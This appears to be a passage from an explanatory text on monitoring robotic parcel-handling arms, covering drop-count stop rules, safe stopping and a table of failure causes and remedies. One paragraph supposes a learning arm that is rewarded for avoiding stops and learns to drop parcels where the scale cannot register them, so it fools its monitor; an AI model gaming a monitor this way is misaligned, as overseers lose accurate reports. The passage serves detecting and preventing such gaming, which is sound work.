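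The monitor can react to the number of drops without identifying their cause. Suppose it stops the arm after five drops in any block of 100 parcels. At its usual 1% drop rate, Arm B reaches five drops in about 0.34% of blocks, or about one false stop every 29,000 parcels. If a damaged cup raises the rate to 5%, the monitor will stop the arm in 56% of blocks, and the arm has less than a 2% chance of completing five blocks without being stopped. The same rule would never stop Arm A, which drops exactly one parcel per block.

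Stopping must itself be safe. If the monitor cuts all power to an arm that is holding a parcel by suction, the parcel falls. A better stop freezes the arm and keeps the pump running until someone has put a support under the parcel. The pump therefore needs a backup power supply, and engineers should test the sequence by cutting the main power.

If a learning arm loses lifts whenever it is stopped, training may reward it for avoiding stops. It can do that by carrying parcels properly or by dropping them where the scale does not register the loss. The engineers should therefore also compare the arm's record with a measure not used in its training, such as a weekly count of parcels delivered to customers. If the scale registers fewer losses but customers receive no more parcels, the arm has learned to avoid the monitor.

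The table lists the tests and remedies for each cause. Engineers who don't yet know the cause can start with the net, the valve and the safe stop, which work for every cause.

| Cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise from wear | Measure the rate over many parcels; check whether it rises with age | Replace the part; add a second arm with no shared causes of failure |
| Planned noise | Replay the recorded seed and look for drops it does not explain | Lower the rate or switch the noise off; give each arm its own seed |
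| Schedule | Examine the gaps in parcels and in minutes; set counters and clocks forward | Correct the code; until then, restart before the limit and stagger the arms |
| Condition | Sort failures by circumstance; test rare inputs and remove expected signals | Repair the weak part or keep such inputs away; test again when the inputs change |
| Goal-directed deviation | Change what a deviation earns, in randomly chosen blocks; check ordinary work without warning | Correct the reward or the requirement and retrain; block the action outside the software; keep one measure out of training |
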